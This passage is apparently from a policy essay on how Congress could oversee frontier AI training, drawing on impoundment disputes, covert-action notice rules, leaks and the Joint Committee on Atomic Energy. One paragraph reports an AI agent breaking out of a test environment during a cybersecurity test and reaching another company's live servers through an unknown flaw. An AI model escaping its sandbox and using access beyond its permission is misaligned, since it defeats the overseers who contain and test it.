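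It is also unclear who could enforce the rider. The marijuana defendants could go to court because they faced prison, but few people could show that a training run in a government laboratory had harmed them personally. The GAO could declare the spending illegal, and the Appropriations Committees could cut the agency's budget the following year, but the model would already exist by then.

### When a president refuses to spend

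Presidents sometimes decline to spend money that Congress has appropriated, a practice called impoundment. President Nixon did this on a large scale. Congress had provided up to $11 billion over two years for sewage works, and Nixon ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to release no more than $5 billion. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975) the Supreme Court held that the agency had to make the full amount available. The justices relied on the wording of the water pollution law and did not decide whether the Constitution gives presidents a power to impound.

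By then Congress had passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel funds must send Congress a special message, and may hold the money back for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers a bill to cancel it. If no bill passes, the administration must release the money. The comptroller general, who heads the GAO, can sue to enforce this. In July 2025 Trump became the first president since 1992 to get a cancellation bill passed under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

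On 28 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on 30 September. Fewer than 45 days remained, so the administration could hold the money until it expired, even if Congress did nothing. Critics and supporters call this a pocket rescission. The White House budget office argues that the Act allows withholding for the full 45 days, even near the end of the fiscal year. The GAO replies that an agency can't make expired money available, so it must release the money while there is still time to use it. The GAO's reading fits the purpose of the Act much better, because the budget office's reading lets a president cancel any one-year appropriation by waiting until late August.

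Aid groups had already sued over the withheld money. A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 on 13 August that only the GAO could sue under the Act, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). The court revised its opinion two weeks later and left open whether the groups could sue under the spending law instead. They did, and Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to commit the funds. He found that officials had discretion over how to spend the money but not over "whether to spend" it, according to SCOTUSblog.

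The Supreme Court suspended his order on 26 September, with three justices dissenting. It found that the government had sufficiently shown that the Act barred the groups' suit, though CBS News noted that this finding was only preliminary. The money expired four days later. A commentator on SCOTUSblog called the government's reading of the Act "utterly implausible" and criticised the Court for explaining its own view in a single sentence.

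Opponents have filed more than 160 lawsuits over the administration's spending decisions, by one count cited in The Regulatory Review's *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (2026). Only three had reached the Supreme Court by July 2026, all as emergency requests. Two of these concerned cancelled education and health research grants. The Court sent challenges to the cancellations to a specialised claims court, but let an ordinary court rule on the health agency's general policy for future grants. None of the three orders finally settles whether a pocket rescission is legal.

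### Orders to spend and bans on spending

These disputes matter more for a law that promotes safety than for a ban on training. If Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million to test frontier models, a president who dislikes the testing can delay the money, send Congress a late request to cancel it, and let the funds expire. The center's staff and the developers waiting for tests might have no way to sue.

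A president cannot use the same method to defeat a rider that forbids the Energy Department to train a frontier model, because withholding the money also stops the training, as Congress wanted. To defy the ban, officials have to spend money on something the law forbids, and they need other officials to sign contracts and approve payments that could expose them to prosecution. Nobody has ever been convicted under the Antideficiency Act, so the threat is weaker than it sounds, but the act gives a reluctant official a legal reason to refuse.

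A president can still try to use money appropriated for other purposes. In 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than Trump had requested, and the administration moved about $6 billion from military accounts to build more. The Supreme Court let construction continue with part of that money because the groups challenging it probably had no right to sue. Congress had refused the larger sum but had not explicitly forbidden the use of other funds, so an AI rider should include that prohibition.

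Congress can also protect an order to spend by attaching it to a ban. It could fund the center's tests and forbid any agency to start a frontier run until the center has published its results. A president who withheld the testing money could not then lawfully start the government's own run. Private developers would be unaffected unless Congress had also made their licences depend on the tests.

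## Secret briefings and leaks

During the Second World War, officials chose which members of Congress to tell about the atomic bomb and how much to tell them. Congress has since made some secret briefings compulsory. The most detailed rules concern covert actions, which are operations to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's role. A few members learn of a covert action before the executive carries it out, but they cannot stop it. Their experience is the best evidence of how much control a legislature gains from knowledge alone.

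### The covert-action law

Before an agency carries out a covert action, the president must sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) requires the finding to name every agency with a significant role and to specify whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will pay for the action or help carry it out. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours.

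In 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, Congress barred findings from approving something that has already happened. *The Agency and the Hill*, Snider's history of the CIA's relations with Congress, describes a finding of December 1985 in which President Reagan retroactively approved a missile shipment to Iran. Reagan also ordered the CIA not to tell the intelligence committees, because he feared that they would object and that someone would leak the plan. The committees learned of the arms sales eleven months later, after a Lebanese newspaper reported them.

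The president must normally report each finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" the president may instead tell only the Gang of Eight: the party leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress created this exception in 1980, after President Carter attempted to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling anyone in Congress in advance. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, was furious and suggested telling a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

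When the president limits notice in this way, the other committee members must still receive a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must either show them the finding or send the Gang of Eight a new statement of reasons for withholding it. The law sets no limit on how often the president can renew the restriction.

| Type of activity | Who in Congress learns of it | When | Basis |
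|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts | Statute |
| Unusually sensitive covert action | Gang of Eight | Before it starts | Statute |
| Covert action without prior notice | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion", with reasons | Statute |
| Unusually sensitive intelligence gathering | Chairs and senior minority members of both committees ("Gang of Four") | When the agency chooses | Custom |
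| Open military action | Congress, in a written report | Within 48 hours of its start | War Powers Resolution |

None of these rules requires the committees' consent. Under a nearby section of the U.S. Code, their approval is not a "condition precedent" to any intelligence activity. Senator Howard Baker had pushed for such a clause in 1980. After the *Chadha* decision in 1983, a committee veto would have been void even without it.

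### The Rockefeller letter

On 17 July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret National Security Agency (NSA) programme that intercepted some Americans' international communications without court orders. The committee's chair, the leaders of its House counterpart and the heads of the CIA and NSA also attended. The programme fell under the Gang of Four custom rather than the covert-action law because it gathered intelligence.

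That day Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand and kept a copy of the letter. Media Matters (2006) quotes him as saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", could not consult staff or counsel, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The surveillance was still running when the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. President Bush defended it, and Rockefeller released the letter a few days after the story appeared, UPI (2005) reported.

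Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, said in The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has powerful tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". The White House answered Democrats who complained of having too little information by saying that they "were briefed and informed", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*. In The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, Cheney dismisses Rockefeller's letter as an attempt to protect himself and says that nobody in the briefings objected.

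Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have done more, for example by asking the committee to investigate. But most of the committee did not know about the programme, so Rockefeller could not explain the request without revealing the secret. His letter had no visible effect on the surveillance. In May 2006 the administration agreed to brief both full committees. *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Administration's Decision* (2006), issued by his office, welcomed this as long overdue. By then the programme had been public for five months, and the Senate committee was about to hold a hearing on the nomination of Michael Hayden, who had run it, to lead the CIA. The publicity and the nomination probably did more than the letter to bring about the briefings.

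### Are the limits on members legally binding?

Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained in 2006 that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired that committee, said he could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert to restricted briefings during George W. Bush's presidency. However, the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* found that arguably no statute restricts what leaders share with their own committees or sets rules for cleared staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* drew attention to the same finding, that the ban on internal sharing seems to rest on convention.

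The senators who sponsored the 1980 exception expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The committees have not written any general procedures. In 2009 the House committee voted to let each intelligence committee, not the president, set the rules for limited briefings. President Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and the House settled for the 180-day review and other smaller changes.

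The custom survives largely because the executive decides how much to disclose at each briefing, so a leader who brings an uninvited technical adviser may be told less at the next one. Congress could change this by rule or statute. For AI it would have to, because few congressional leaders could judge a training plan without expert help.

### Objections that changed an operation

In 1988 Reagan approved a plan for the CIA to help Panamanian officers remove the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, by force if necessary. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 13 to 1 to ask Reagan to withdraw the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that the committee feared the coup might lead to Noriega's assassination, and an executive order prohibited American involvement in assassinations. According to Snider, the administration thought the committee was overreacting but promised to warn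 Noriega if it learned that its partners planned to kill him. It also increased non-lethal aid to his opponents.

A year later President George H. W. Bush told the committee that this promise no longer applied, and the committee did not insist on it. In October 1989 other officers, who had refused CIA help, tried to overthrow Noriega and failed. He had them executed. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, publicly blamed the committee's earlier objections and funding cuts for the lack of US support. The committee's chair, David Boren, replied that the administration had received all the money and authority it had asked for. Members who object to a secret plan may share the blame for what happens without it, and they cannot fully defend themselves in public.

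Nancy Pelosi had more success in 2004, when she was House minority leader and so one of the Gang of Eight. The Bush administration had proposed a covert operation to help its preferred candidates in Iraq's elections. Members of both parties questioned the plan, and Pelosi "came unglued", according to a source quoted in Rediff's *CIA's Iraq plan shot down* (2004). The administration scaled the plan back.

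Congress's control of funding also gives objectors some leverage. The CIA can start a covert action from a reserve fund without asking Congress, but it needs Congress to refill the fund each year. Agencies may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. Objectors can therefore influence an operation that lasts several years more easily than one that ends within months, and most training runs end within months.

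Snider concludes that most administrations back off if a committee still opposes an operation after a full discussion, because they want Congress on their side if the operation fails or becomes public. He thinks this has happened rarely, but often enough for presidents to take the committees seriously. The evidence probably overstates how often committees succeed, because a protest that changes nothing is less likely to become known. Rockefeller's protest became known only because a newspaper had exposed the programme.

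### Making a secret public

A member of Congress cannot be prosecuted for describing a secret operation on the House or Senate floor. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from questioning members "in any other place" about their speeches and debates. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed thousands of pages in its record. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected what Gravel and his aides did at the meeting, but not his arrangements for a private publisher to print the papers.

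The clause does not stop a chamber from disciplining its own members. Both chambers also have a formal route for disclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017), an intelligence committee can vote to release classified information it holds if it finds that disclosure would serve the public interest. In the Senate, the committee must first notify the president, who has five days to object in writing. If the president objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and can order the release by majority vote.

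This gives a Senate majority the final decision, at least under the Senate's own rules, but the committee has to start the process. A single member of the minority can only break the rules or stay silent. The House committee used a similar procedure in 2018 to release a Republican memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump favoured the release, so it was a poor test of whether Congress would defy a president.

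A developer that briefed Congress would face the same risk. If a senator read its training plan aloud on the floor, the company could not sue the senator.

### Who leaks

Presidents usually justify limited notice by citing the danger of leaks from Congress, and some leaks have occurred. In January 1987 NBC News reported the contents of the Senate Intelligence Committee's draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. Senator Patrick Leahy, the committee's vice chair until that month, had let a reporter look through the draft, and he gave up his seat on the committee. The Heritage Foundation's *Leaky Leahy Seeks Sensitive Info Again*, a hostile opinion piece, calls this one of the most serious breaches in the committee's history. Leahy said the draft was unclassified, so the leak is weak evidence that members give away state secrets, though it was a clear breach of the committee's trust.

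The Senate Intelligence Committee then tightened its rules, with the support of both party leaders. It would remove members and dismiss staff who leaked classified information. Members also agreed to leave classified documents, and their notes on classified briefings, in the committee's rooms.

Congress has seldom punished its members for leaking. The most serious modern case arose in June 2002, while the two intelligence committees were jointly investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA's director told the committees in secret about two messages the agency had intercepted the day before the attacks, and hours later CNN quoted them. The committees' leaders asked the FBI to find the source. Its agents asked members to take lie-detector tests, although the committees were examining the FBI's own failures. Investigators suspected Senator Richard Shelby, who denied leaking. The Justice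 Department did not prosecute him, and the Senate Ethics Committee closed the case in 2005. Fox News' *Congressional Leaks* lists several older cases, including one in 1975 in which the House ethics committee dismissed charges that a member had revealed CIA activities in Chile.

The executive also leaks, sometimes on purpose. When a newspaper revealed a covert plan against Noriega in 1988, Boren and the senior Republican on the Senate committee said reporters had called them before the committee was briefed. They accused the administration of leaking the plan to make the committee look unreliable, according to Time. The newspaper's editors said they had used sources in both branches. Dave Durenberger, a Republican chair of the same committee, complained that his staff worked under stricter press rules than executive officials did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Security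 Leaks Criticized*. In March 2025, senior officials discussed the timing of air strikes on Yemen in a group chat to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist.

Nobody has produced a reliable count of leaks by branch. In 2017 Republicans on the Senate's homeland security committee listed at least 125 news articles that they said contained harmful leaks from the first months of Trump's presidency. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *US Senate report on leaks and national security is deeply flawed* (2017) objected that the list publicised the names of more than 100 reporters. The list also counts articles, which does not establish who the leakers were. The executive has more opportunity to leak, since roughly four million people held or were eligible for security clearances in 2019, while Congress has only 535 voting members.

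A simple model helps to separate good and bad reasons for excluding Congress. If *n* people know a secret and each has the same independent chance *p* of leaking it:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 per cent for eight people and 30 per cent for 36, the combined size of the two intelligence committees when Snider wrote in 2008. If 500 officials already know, it is over 99 per cent before anyone tells Congress. People differ in their motives and discretion, and politicians talk to reporters more than most officials do. Still, the argument for keeping the Gang of Eight out is strongest when hardly anyone else knows. Intelligence committee leaders knew about Osama bin Laden's compound for months before the raid of May 2011, and the information did not leak.

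### Disputes over notice since 2025

US aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. Republican leaders had advance notice. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, received a short call with few details, while Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, learned of the attack only afterwards. Days later, someone leaked an early intelligence assessment that the strikes had set back Iran's programme by only a few months. In response, the White House said it would share less classified information with Congress, though it had not shown that the leak came from Congress.

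In October 2025 Warner complained that the administration had briefed only Republican senators on its strikes against boats suspected of carrying drugs. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The administration did not tell even the Gang of Eight in advance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was not the kind of mission that allowed prior notice, and Trump said Congress tends to leak. More than 150 aircraft took part, so a large number of military personnel must have known something beforehand. Some Democrats said officials had assured them in earlier briefings that the administration was not trying to change Venezuela's government.

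Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Rubio called the Gang of Eight and reached seven of them, according to the White House. That was better notice than in January, but leaders told of a decision hours before the first strike have almost no chance to change it.

The administration could argue that it broke no covert-action rule in these cases, because Section 3093 excludes "traditional" military activities and the government openly acknowledged the attacks. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress before hostilities "in every possible instance", but courts have avoided enforcing it. The Gang of Eight is legally entitled to advance notice of some covert actions, but only custom supports its expectation of notice for much larger military operations. Congress could similarly go without notice of AI projects if it relied on custom,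 or if it defined the duty to notify so narrowly that officials could avoid it by putting a project in another category.

### When the CIA searched the Senate's files

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that committee staff read its documents in a building in Virginia, on computers the agency supplied. It agreed to keep out of a section of the network reserved for the staff's own work.

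The staff found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the reserved section to find out how the committee had obtained them, and the agency's acting general counsel reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. In March Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, accused the CIA on the Senate floor of violating the separation of powers. The CIA's director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked Senate computers. In July the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side. A review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment for the five employees.

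A developer could monitor a committee that inspects its training run. The developer will not want its code or model weights to leave its computers, so it will probably offer investigators a room and an account on its network. The developer could then record which files they open and what they search for. If the investigators use the developer's AI model to read thousands of pages of test results, the developer may also receive their questions. Congress would need its own equipment for notes and analysis, and a law that punishes the developer for monitoring it.

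### What a briefing on a training run would contain

Covert-action law doesn't require notice of a commercial training run, because a company isn't a government agency and building a model doesn't in itself influence conditions abroad. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that the law covers cyber capabilities when an agency uses them in a covert action. The president would therefore need a finding to use an AI model for secret sabotage abroad, but not to train it.

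If the NSA trained a frontier model for intelligence work, it would probably have to tell the intelligence committees, which have a general right to hear about significant planned activities. A closer precedent is the rule that the Pentagon must notify the defence committees and wait 30 days before it starts a special access programme, a classified programme with unusually tight restrictions. Congress could extend that rule to every government-funded frontier training run, including those in the Energy Department's laboratories.

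Requiring private developers to disclose information would take a new law that specified what information. A useful briefing would have to cover at least the following.

| Information | Sensitivity | How Congress could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned computation, chips, sites and dates | Valuable to rivals and investors | Compare with chip purchases and electricity use |
| Training data and methods | Core trade secrets | Let independent experts inspect code and records |
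| Forecast of the model's abilities | Commercially sensitive | Test early versions during training |
| Dangerous abilities of the developer's latest model | Some details could help attackers | Have another team repeat the tests |
| Protection against theft | Details could help thieves | Hire specialists to try to break in |
| Conditions for pausing the run | Low | Compare with the developer's later decisions |
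| Past accidents and objections from staff | Embarrassing, but rarely a trade secret | Interview employees without managers present |

Before training starts, the developer can only forecast the model's abilities, so the committee would need at least one more briefing during the run, when the developer has results from a partly trained model and can still stop the run. The covert-action timetable would be too slow. The developer with 25,000 chips in the opening example would finish its run in about 116 days, two months before the 180-day review could open a restricted notice to the full committees.

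The most damaging leak would reveal a company's training methods. A competitor gains little from learning that a company plans to use 10^26 operations, but a single leaked sentence could contain an idea that halves the computation needed. Committee members can probably judge most safety questions without knowing the methods. They could leave the methods to a few cleared experts, who would report whether the company's claims are accurate. The existence of a large run is much harder to keep secret, because employees, chip suppliers and electricity companies already know a lot about it.

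Classification rules would not automatically protect this information. The government can classify only material that it owns, produces or controls, which excludes most of a private company's plans. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public could not use that law to obtain documents a developer had given to a committee. But no law would prevent a member from reading them out in the chamber. Members could also profit from the documents, since news that a developer had postponed its largest training run could move chipmakers' share prices. A 2012 law bans members from trading on information they learn through their work, but violations are difficult to prove.

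### Who could check what a developer says

Members of Congress rarely have a technical background. Rockefeller's remark that he was no technician would apply to most of them in a briefing on AI, and a developer's executives would know far more than anyone else in the room. A company can then mislead a committee without lying, by choosing a lenient test or reporting an average that hides a dangerous result.

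Congress once had its own body for such work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office had about 140 permanent staff and a governing board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified information. The paper concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be the basis for policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year, though the law that created it is still in force.

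The Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology team since 2019, and the Congressional Research Service employs some specialists, but neither routinely tests frontier models. The Commerce Department's AI centre does, but it answers to the president, so a committee that doubted the administration's account would be relying on the administration's own testers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had its own expert staff and a legal right to full information about the nuclear programme. The intelligence committees' leaders have neither in their most restricted briefings.

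Reviving the technology office would give Congress advice but no access to AI companies, since the office mostly studied policy questions and had no inspectors inside companies. A law could give cleared congressional staff the right to run their own tests on a developer's models and see the raw results. Hiring qualified staff would be difficult because AI companies pay experienced researchers many times what Congress can. Contracts with outside evaluators would help if the evaluators did not get most of their income from the same developers.

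### AI companies' briefings in 2026

AI companies already brief members of Congress, but the companies largely choose when and about what. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief administration officials and lawmakers on the company's next family of models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). An OpenAI executive said the meetings would partly cover how the models would affect work.

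Altman and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang were also due to meet Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and a member of the Gang of Eight. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, reported that Warner's spokesperson would not give the agenda. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents, built on GPT-5.6, had broken out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity test. The agent had found an unknown software flaw and reached the live servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

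In such meetings, a senator can hear about an accident directly from a chief executive, ask follow-up questions and perhaps learn things that the company would not publish. But no statute required OpenAI to hold these briefings, give every committee member the same information or leave a written record. A company could use such briefings to build support before a vote, and a member could later find, as Rockefeller did, that others treated attendance as approval.

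Lawmakers know even less about companies' agreements with the White House. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Companies had made similar complaints. In June, the same month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch, the government also imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

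Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the details of a security measure could help someone defeat it, and companies may admit weaknesses more readily in private. Those reasons do not justify keeping the measures from cleared members of Congress. A notice law could borrow the written finding from section 3093 and require the executive to record, with reasons, every request that a developer delay, change or withdraw a model, and to send that record to the relevant committees within a few days. If the request concerned a training run, members would learn of it while the run could still be stopped or restarted. They would also have a written record if officials later gave a different account.

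## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977, oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made US nuclear weapons and later licensed nuclear power stations. The committee had expert staff and a legal right to know what the agency was doing with this secret technology. No other group of American legislators has shared control of a dangerous technology so fully. Its members mostly used that control to expand the nuclear programme faster.

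### How Congress designed it

In September 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee to study atomic energy. The Truman administration's allies in the House preferred to leave the subject to existing committees, and the House did not act. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee, which he chaired. McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created both the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the joint committee. Some representatives disliked giving the AEC's five commissioners so much power, which may be why they accepted such a strong committee to oversee the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of the committee as a model for Congress.

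The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each nine from one party. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to it, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send bills to the floor. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep it "fully and currently informed." In 1954 Congress gave the Defense Department the same duty for its atomic work and ordered all other agencies to answer the committee's requests for information about atomic energy. Most committees at the time could have only four professional and six clerical staff, but the joint committee could hire as many experts as it thought necessary and borrow staff from the AEC. It usually employed about 20 people.

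Decisions took a majority of all 18 members voting together. When one party controlled both chambers, the usual division was:

majority party: 5 senators + 5 representatives = 10 votes

minority party: 4 senators + 4 representatives = 8 votes

If one member of the majority party voted with the minority, the vote was tied and the motion failed. The committee would have been split 9 to 9 if each party had controlled one chamber, but that never happened while it existed.

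The committee sent identical reports to both chambers, so the House and Senate usually passed the same text. If their versions differed, joint committee members negotiated the compromise. Other members of Congress had little basis for objecting because they could not see the secret data. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971. The committee's access to secrets therefore gave it power over the rest of Congress as well as over the executive.

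### Waiting periods, nominees and budgets

From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit any planned exchange of secret atomic data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session before going ahead. Congress later added waiting periods for agreements on nuclear cooperation, long-term electricity contracts and certain payments to contractors. The committee could waive some of these periods.

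In 1954 the Eisenhower administration wanted the AEC to buy electricity from a private group whose new plant would feed the federal Tennessee Valley Authority's network. That November, Republicans used their ten-to-eight majority on the committee to waive the waiting period for the contract. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and in January 1955 the committee withdrew the waiver and called for the contract's cancellation. Eisenhower cancelled it in July, after the city of Memphis decided to build its own power plant. A committee probably could not hold this waiver power today because of the ruling against the second airport board.

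The committee rarely needed to object formally. AEC officials consulted it before they made decisions, since its members wrote the agency's laws and its senators held the hearings on the agency's nominees. Lewis Strauss, who became the AEC's chair in 1953, tried to keep some information from the committee because he also advised President Eisenhower in confidence. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the opposition to him. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the next year Anderson helped persuade the Senate to reject Strauss's nomination as commerce secretary by 49 votes to 46. Strauss's successor at the AEC, John McCone, won confirmation after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency. McCone later supported the committee's projects even when they conflicted with the president's budget.

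The committee was weaker when its members disagreed. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chair, reorganised the agency's staff without the committee's consent. Some members resented this and others admired it, so the reorganisation stood.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Truman had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful. The AEC's scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against it, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. McMahon, who by then chaired the joint committee, wanted the bomb, as did William Borden, who ran the committee's staff. In November Borden drafted a letter in which McMahon warned Truman of catastrophe if the Soviet Union built the weapon first. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

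A political scientist quoted by the Congressional Research Service lists the decision among the achievements credited to the committee. That probably overstates the committee's role, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary also wanted the bomb. But the committee plainly did nothing to restrain the executive here, and it pressed the president to overrule the doubts of the agency it oversaw. McMahon kept pushing after the decision, and in 1951 he called for several times as much spending on nuclear weapons.

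Borden's staff gave McMahon a source of advice outside the AEC, but it was less cautious than the agency's own. A committee on AI whose staff worried mainly about China could similarly push a hesitant licensing agency to approve larger training runs.

### Rickover's nuclear navy

Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain, led the project to power submarines with nuclear reactors. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, and could turn to the joint committee when his Navy superiors disagreed with him. In 1951 and 1952 Navy boards passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire. Senator Henry Jackson, who had served on the joint committee, and other members of Congress demanded an explanation. The Senate Armed Services Committee held up other officers' promotions, and the Navy promoted Rickover in 1953. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear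 power in January 1955.

This time legislators did overrule part of the executive, but to speed up a programme. The submarines succeeded, so the legislators were probably right. Their support also protected Rickover from the scrutiny that other officers faced. When Symington joined the committee, he was disturbed by Rickover's influence over it and by the billions of dollars the nuclear ships cost.

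A determined defence secretary could still refuse the committee. In 1963 Robert McNamara decided to build a new aircraft carrier with conventional engines, although the committee had urged him to give it a reactor.

### Nuclear weapons and allies

The committee did more to restrain the sharing of weapons with allies, though not at first. In 1947 its leaders learned, through their access to secrets, of a wartime agreement that required British consent before the United States could use the atomic bomb against another country. Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, the Iowa Republican who then chaired the committee, objected strongly, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent, which had been a check on the president.

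The 1946 Act stopped the AEC from sharing weapons information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In 1958 Eisenhower asked for more freedom to share. The committee agreed, but the new law limited the most sensitive design information to allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own weapons, and at the time only Britain qualified. The law also gave Congress 60 days to block a sharing agreement.

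In late 1960 several committee members, led by Representative Chet Holifield of California, toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos. They saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, some with a single American sentry to prevent unauthorised use. In February 1961 they reported to President Kennedy and called for tighter control. Government laboratories were already developing locks that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered a code, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

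This was the committee's most useful act of restraint, and it did not depend on a veto or a waiting period. Members could inspect the bases in person, and Agnew understood the technical risk. The president also had his own reasons to want tighter control, whereas McMahon's opponents in the hydrogen bomb debate could not count on similar presidential support.

### Lost and leaked secrets

The committee guarded nuclear secrets closely, but it made at least two serious mistakes. On 1 November 1949, while arguing on television for stricter secrecy, committee member Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado said that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. His remark helped make the hydrogen bomb debate public before Truman had decided whether to develop the bomb.

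The second mistake began with a history of the hydrogen bomb project that Borden's staff wrote, partly to show that Oppenheimer and others had delayed the weapon. They sent a six-page extract, which contained some of the most sensitive facts about the bomb's design, to John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the bomb, and asked him to check it. Wheeler lost it on an overnight train to Washington in January 1953. The FBI searched the train and questioned passengers but never found the document, and nobody has shown that it reached the Soviet Union. Eisenhower, who had just taken office, was furious. Borden left the committee within months, and in November he wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The letter led to the hearing at which Oppenheimer lost his security clearance.

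Two known lapses in 30 years are not many for a committee with such wide access. The second is more relevant to AI because the committee's staff had written the secret document themselves. Staff who inspect a developer would also write summaries of its training methods, and a thief might find a clear six-page summary more useful than the developer's own files.

### Reactor safety and the committee's end

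The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which now had to both promote and regulate the nuclear industry. The joint committee favoured promotion. Green and Rosenthal, whose 1961 study the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, saw the committee's "positive sense of mission" as its defining trait. Its members shared a belief in nuclear power and worked to bring it about.

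Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors while one accident could bankrupt them. An AEC study of March 1957 estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Later that year Congress passed a law sponsored by two committee members, Representative Melvin Price and Senator Anderson. It capped total compensation for an accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. The cap was 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case, so victims would have borne most of the loss unless Congress voted more money.

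The committee did sometimes press the AEC on safety. In 1956 the agency approved an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers were not satisfied that the reactor would be safe. Anderson protested, and the 1957 law required the AEC to publish the advisers' reports on proposed reactors. A subcommittee also held public hearings that year on radioactive fallout from weapons tests. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though the accident injured nobody.

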